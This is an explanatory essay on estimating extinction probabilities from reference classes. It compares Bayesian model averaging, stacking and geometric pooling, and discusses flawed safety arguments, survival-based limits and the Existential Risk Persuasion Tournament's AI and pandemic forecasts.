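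Wars and plagues are the only reference class with many events. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* puts the base rate for natural plagues at about 25% a century, or 1 in 350 a year. For war, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy, who put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk of extinction that year was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 2,000. The "one in 1,000" is a guess, because no war or plague has killed everyone.

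### Eighty years without the event

Suppose a forecaster has three reference classes, each with a constant annual rate. The first rate, 1 in a million, is close to the extinction rate of mammals. The second, 1 in 10,000, is close to that of displaced species. The third, 1 in 100, is a pessimist's guess about new technologies. The forecaster gives the classes equal prior weights and scores them on 80 years without the event.

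| Annual rate | Probability of 80 safe years | BMA weight | Contribution to the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 44.8% | 18% | 0.183% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.2% | 41% | 0.004% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 41% | 0.00004% |

The pooled rate is about 0.19% a year, and 98% of it comes from the highest class. Both versions of pseudo-BMA give the same answer. Stacking puts all the weight on the lowest rate, as it does with any record that contains no events, so its forecast from the same record is 1 in a million a year, almost 1,900 times lower.

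BMA's answer depends mainly on the prior weight of the highest-rate class. The next table varies that weight and divides the remaining prior weight equally between the other two classes.

| Prior weight of the 1-in-100 class | Its weight after 80 years | Pooled annual rate | Share of the rate from that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0095% | 47% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 0.052% | 91% |
| 33% | 18% | 0.19% | 98% |
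| 50% | 31% | 0.31% | 99% |

The less alarming classes hardly affect the pooled rate. With equal prior weights, lowering the middle rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 reduces the pooled rate only from 0.188% to 0.183%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend it deciding whether to give the most alarming class a prior weight of 1% or 10%. Observation won't settle this soon, since it would take about 460 safe years for the 1-in-100 class to contribute no more to the pooled rate than the 1-in-10,000 class. As with AGI, the result of stacking would depend largely on the prior for its weights.

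The pooled rate of 0.19% applies only to the coming year. If the event doesn't happen that year, the class with the highest rate loses more weight and the pooled rate falls. Treating 0.19% as constant would give an 85% chance of the event within 1,000 years, while pooling each class's forecast for the whole period gives 22%.

### Arithmetic or geometric mean

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds to the linear pool's arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For rare events, this is almost the same as multiplying the K probabilities and taking the K-th root. Before any update, the arithmetic mean of the three rates is 0.34% a year and the geometric mean is 0.01%. With the BMA weights after 80 years, the weighted means are 0.19% and 0.0035%.

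The case for the arithmetic mean is strongest when the classes are rival hypotheses and one of them is right. If an insurer covered many separate worlds, a third of them with each rate, the event would occur in an average of 0.34% of them in the first year. If the insurer based its premiums on the geometric mean, it would collect about one thirty-fourth of what it paid out.

The geometric mean makes more sense when each number is an expert's overall judgement. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the second may know something important. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, and it falls only to 5.005% if the second expert says 0.01% instead, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability that falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. With the geometric mean of the odds, pooling the forecasts before or after an update also gives the same result, provided the experts agree on how strongly the new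 evidence bears on the question.

There is also some evidence for using the geometric mean of the odds. In 2014, Ville Satopää and co-authors compared ways of combining forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and this method did better than the arithmetic mean. But a method that works for elections and treaties may not work for estimates as low as one in a million, which nobody can check in the same way.

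The geometric mean is also most fragile when an estimate is very low. If the forecaster adds a fourth class with a rate of one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean falls from 0.34% to 0.25%, but the geometric mean falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. A class with a rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other rates were.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%, so the choice between them matters much less there than for extinction. Reference classes are more like rival hypotheses than like experts who have each weighed all the evidence, which favours the arithmetic mean. But with the arithmetic mean, one class with a high rate can account for nearly all of the forecast.

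### The chance that a tiny estimate is wrong

A forecaster might try to escape this by finding a scientific argument that the true rate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why such an argument can't lower the forecast as far as its result suggests. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

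P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

This is a linear pool of two candidates, weighted by the chance that the argument is sound and the chance that it is flawed. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the pooled probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

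An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Ord and colleagues give a rough guide to how common serious flaws are by citing an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals.

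The main case is particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. One feared danger was "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An analysis for one American collider put that risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. For a black-hole disaster at the later Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the physics is wrong.

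Ord and colleagues consider the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than stated. That is true in general, but an estimate of one in a billion can't fall much further. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the forecast is still about one in ten million, 100 times that figure.

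The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which they admit nobody knows how to estimate. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the forecast falls from one in a million to two in a billion. Correcting a flaw also doesn't always raise the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument, and their corrected limit on the risk was lower than the original.

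The correction still helps with the three classes. If there is a 1% chance that the lowest class's reasoning doesn't apply, and the rate in that case is 1 in 1,000, that class's forecast rises from 1 in a million to 11 in a million. Stacking's forecast rises with it, while BMA's hardly changes, so BMA's forecast goes from almost 1,900 times stacking's to about 170 times. The geometric mean of the three rates also more than doubles, to 0.022%.

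### What survival can show

Humans have survived natural hazards for much longer than they have survived their own inventions. If extinction has a constant annual rate μ, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old. The chance of lasting that long is 10% at an annual rate of 1 in 87,000, and less than one in a million at 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain upper limit on the annual rate of natural extinction, and 1 in 87,000 as a likely one. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the likely limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

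Critics, including Milan Ćirković and co-authors in 2010 and David Manheim in 2018, had warned that such a record might mislead, because nobody can look back on their own species' extinction. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, any species able to date its own fossils would find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its past had been. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect.

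Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the objection with four models of how long a species takes to develop scientific observers. In the simplest model, this happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, because when extinction is common, only species that develop early survive to become observers. At an extinction rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, typical observers would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000.

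The objection succeeds only if early observers are practically impossible. In the extreme model, science takes a fixed time, and surviving that long carries no information. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an annual extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, lasting 200,000 years has a probability of about two in a billion, and they ask why someone who accepts such luck should rule out an unusually quick path to science. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is indirect, since making tools is very different from dating fossils, but it suggests the timetable wasn't fixed.

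Other species provide a check that depends less on human survival. The limits are consistent with the fossil record, in which the median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years and 18 mass extinctions occurred in 541 million years.

None of this covers risks that earlier humans did not face. Modern travel could also spread a natural disease much further than before. For such a disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of extinction, modern conditions would have to multiply the natural risk by at least 14 to 870, depending on which limit is right.

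In the 80-year example, the selection effect matters surprisingly little because the record is too short to be strong evidence. If the forecaster accepts the objection completely and learns nothing from survival, the weights stay equal and the pooled rate is 0.34% instead of 0.19%.

### Scoring the classes on smaller disasters

Ord and colleagues suggest that forecasters check a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters where it also predicts those. Stacking and BMA would then have a record that includes real events. The difficulty is extrapolating from the smaller disasters to extinction.

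Suppose disasters that kill at least a million people happen once every 20 years, and the frequency of disasters that kill at least x people is proportional to x^(−a). The annual rate of disasters large enough to kill 8 billion people is then about 1 in 1,800 if a is 0.5, and 1 in 160,000 if a is 1.

The forecaster would expect to have ten disasters to score in 200 years. If the value of a that best fits their sizes is 0.75, the two candidates' log scores differ by only 0.27, and BMA's odds are 1.3 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. The pooled rate is about 1 in 4,100, and 99% of it comes from the candidate with the higher rate, so the forecaster still has the original problem after scoring smaller disasters.

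The curve may also change shape before it reaches extinction. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. By one estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about every 17,000 years, so humans have probably survived about a dozen. Counting each as an extinction would give an extinction rate five times the likely limit.

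The method suits pandemics better than hazards that are nearly all-or-nothing, because those hazards have no smaller versions to count. A collider, for example, would either destroy the planet by producing dangerous strange matter or do no damage.

### Base rates in the forecasting tournament

The largest organised attempt to forecast these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on short-range questions). *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster.

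Hadshar and the institute break these down by cause. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 remain. The last column is the second median divided by the first.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
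| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |

The superforecasters' estimates for the last step, from catastrophe to extinction, vary almost a hundredfold between causes. A reference class that predicted plagues perfectly would therefore be little help to them in estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

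Forecasters could start from the historical rate of natural plagues and adjust it for better medicine. For AI, they mostly argued about mechanisms, such as whether a system could reach people in remote places. Some teams did cite a base rate, the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI, as a reason to doubt that it would arrive in time.

The organisers could not score forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. The superforecasters who did best at this had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. These scores measure knowledge of other people's opinions, which is a drawback if someone uses them as weights. Hadshar notes that superforecasters may have scored well partly because they form a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with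 one another.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 study that tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The equal-weight arithmetic mean of the final medians is 10%, but taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

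Waiting will do little to settle the weights. One of the best questions due to resolve by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. Even survival to 2100 would multiply the odds in the sceptics' favour by just 1.25. For the tournament's medians of 3% and 0.38%, the factor would be 1.03.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have now resolved. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, last updated in January 2026, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. If those averages were typical, each such advance would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by about 2.5. A full comparison would also have to include the advances that forecasters expected but that didn't happen.

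Those questions also test something the two sides of the 2023 study largely agreed on. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and no resolved question has tested that.
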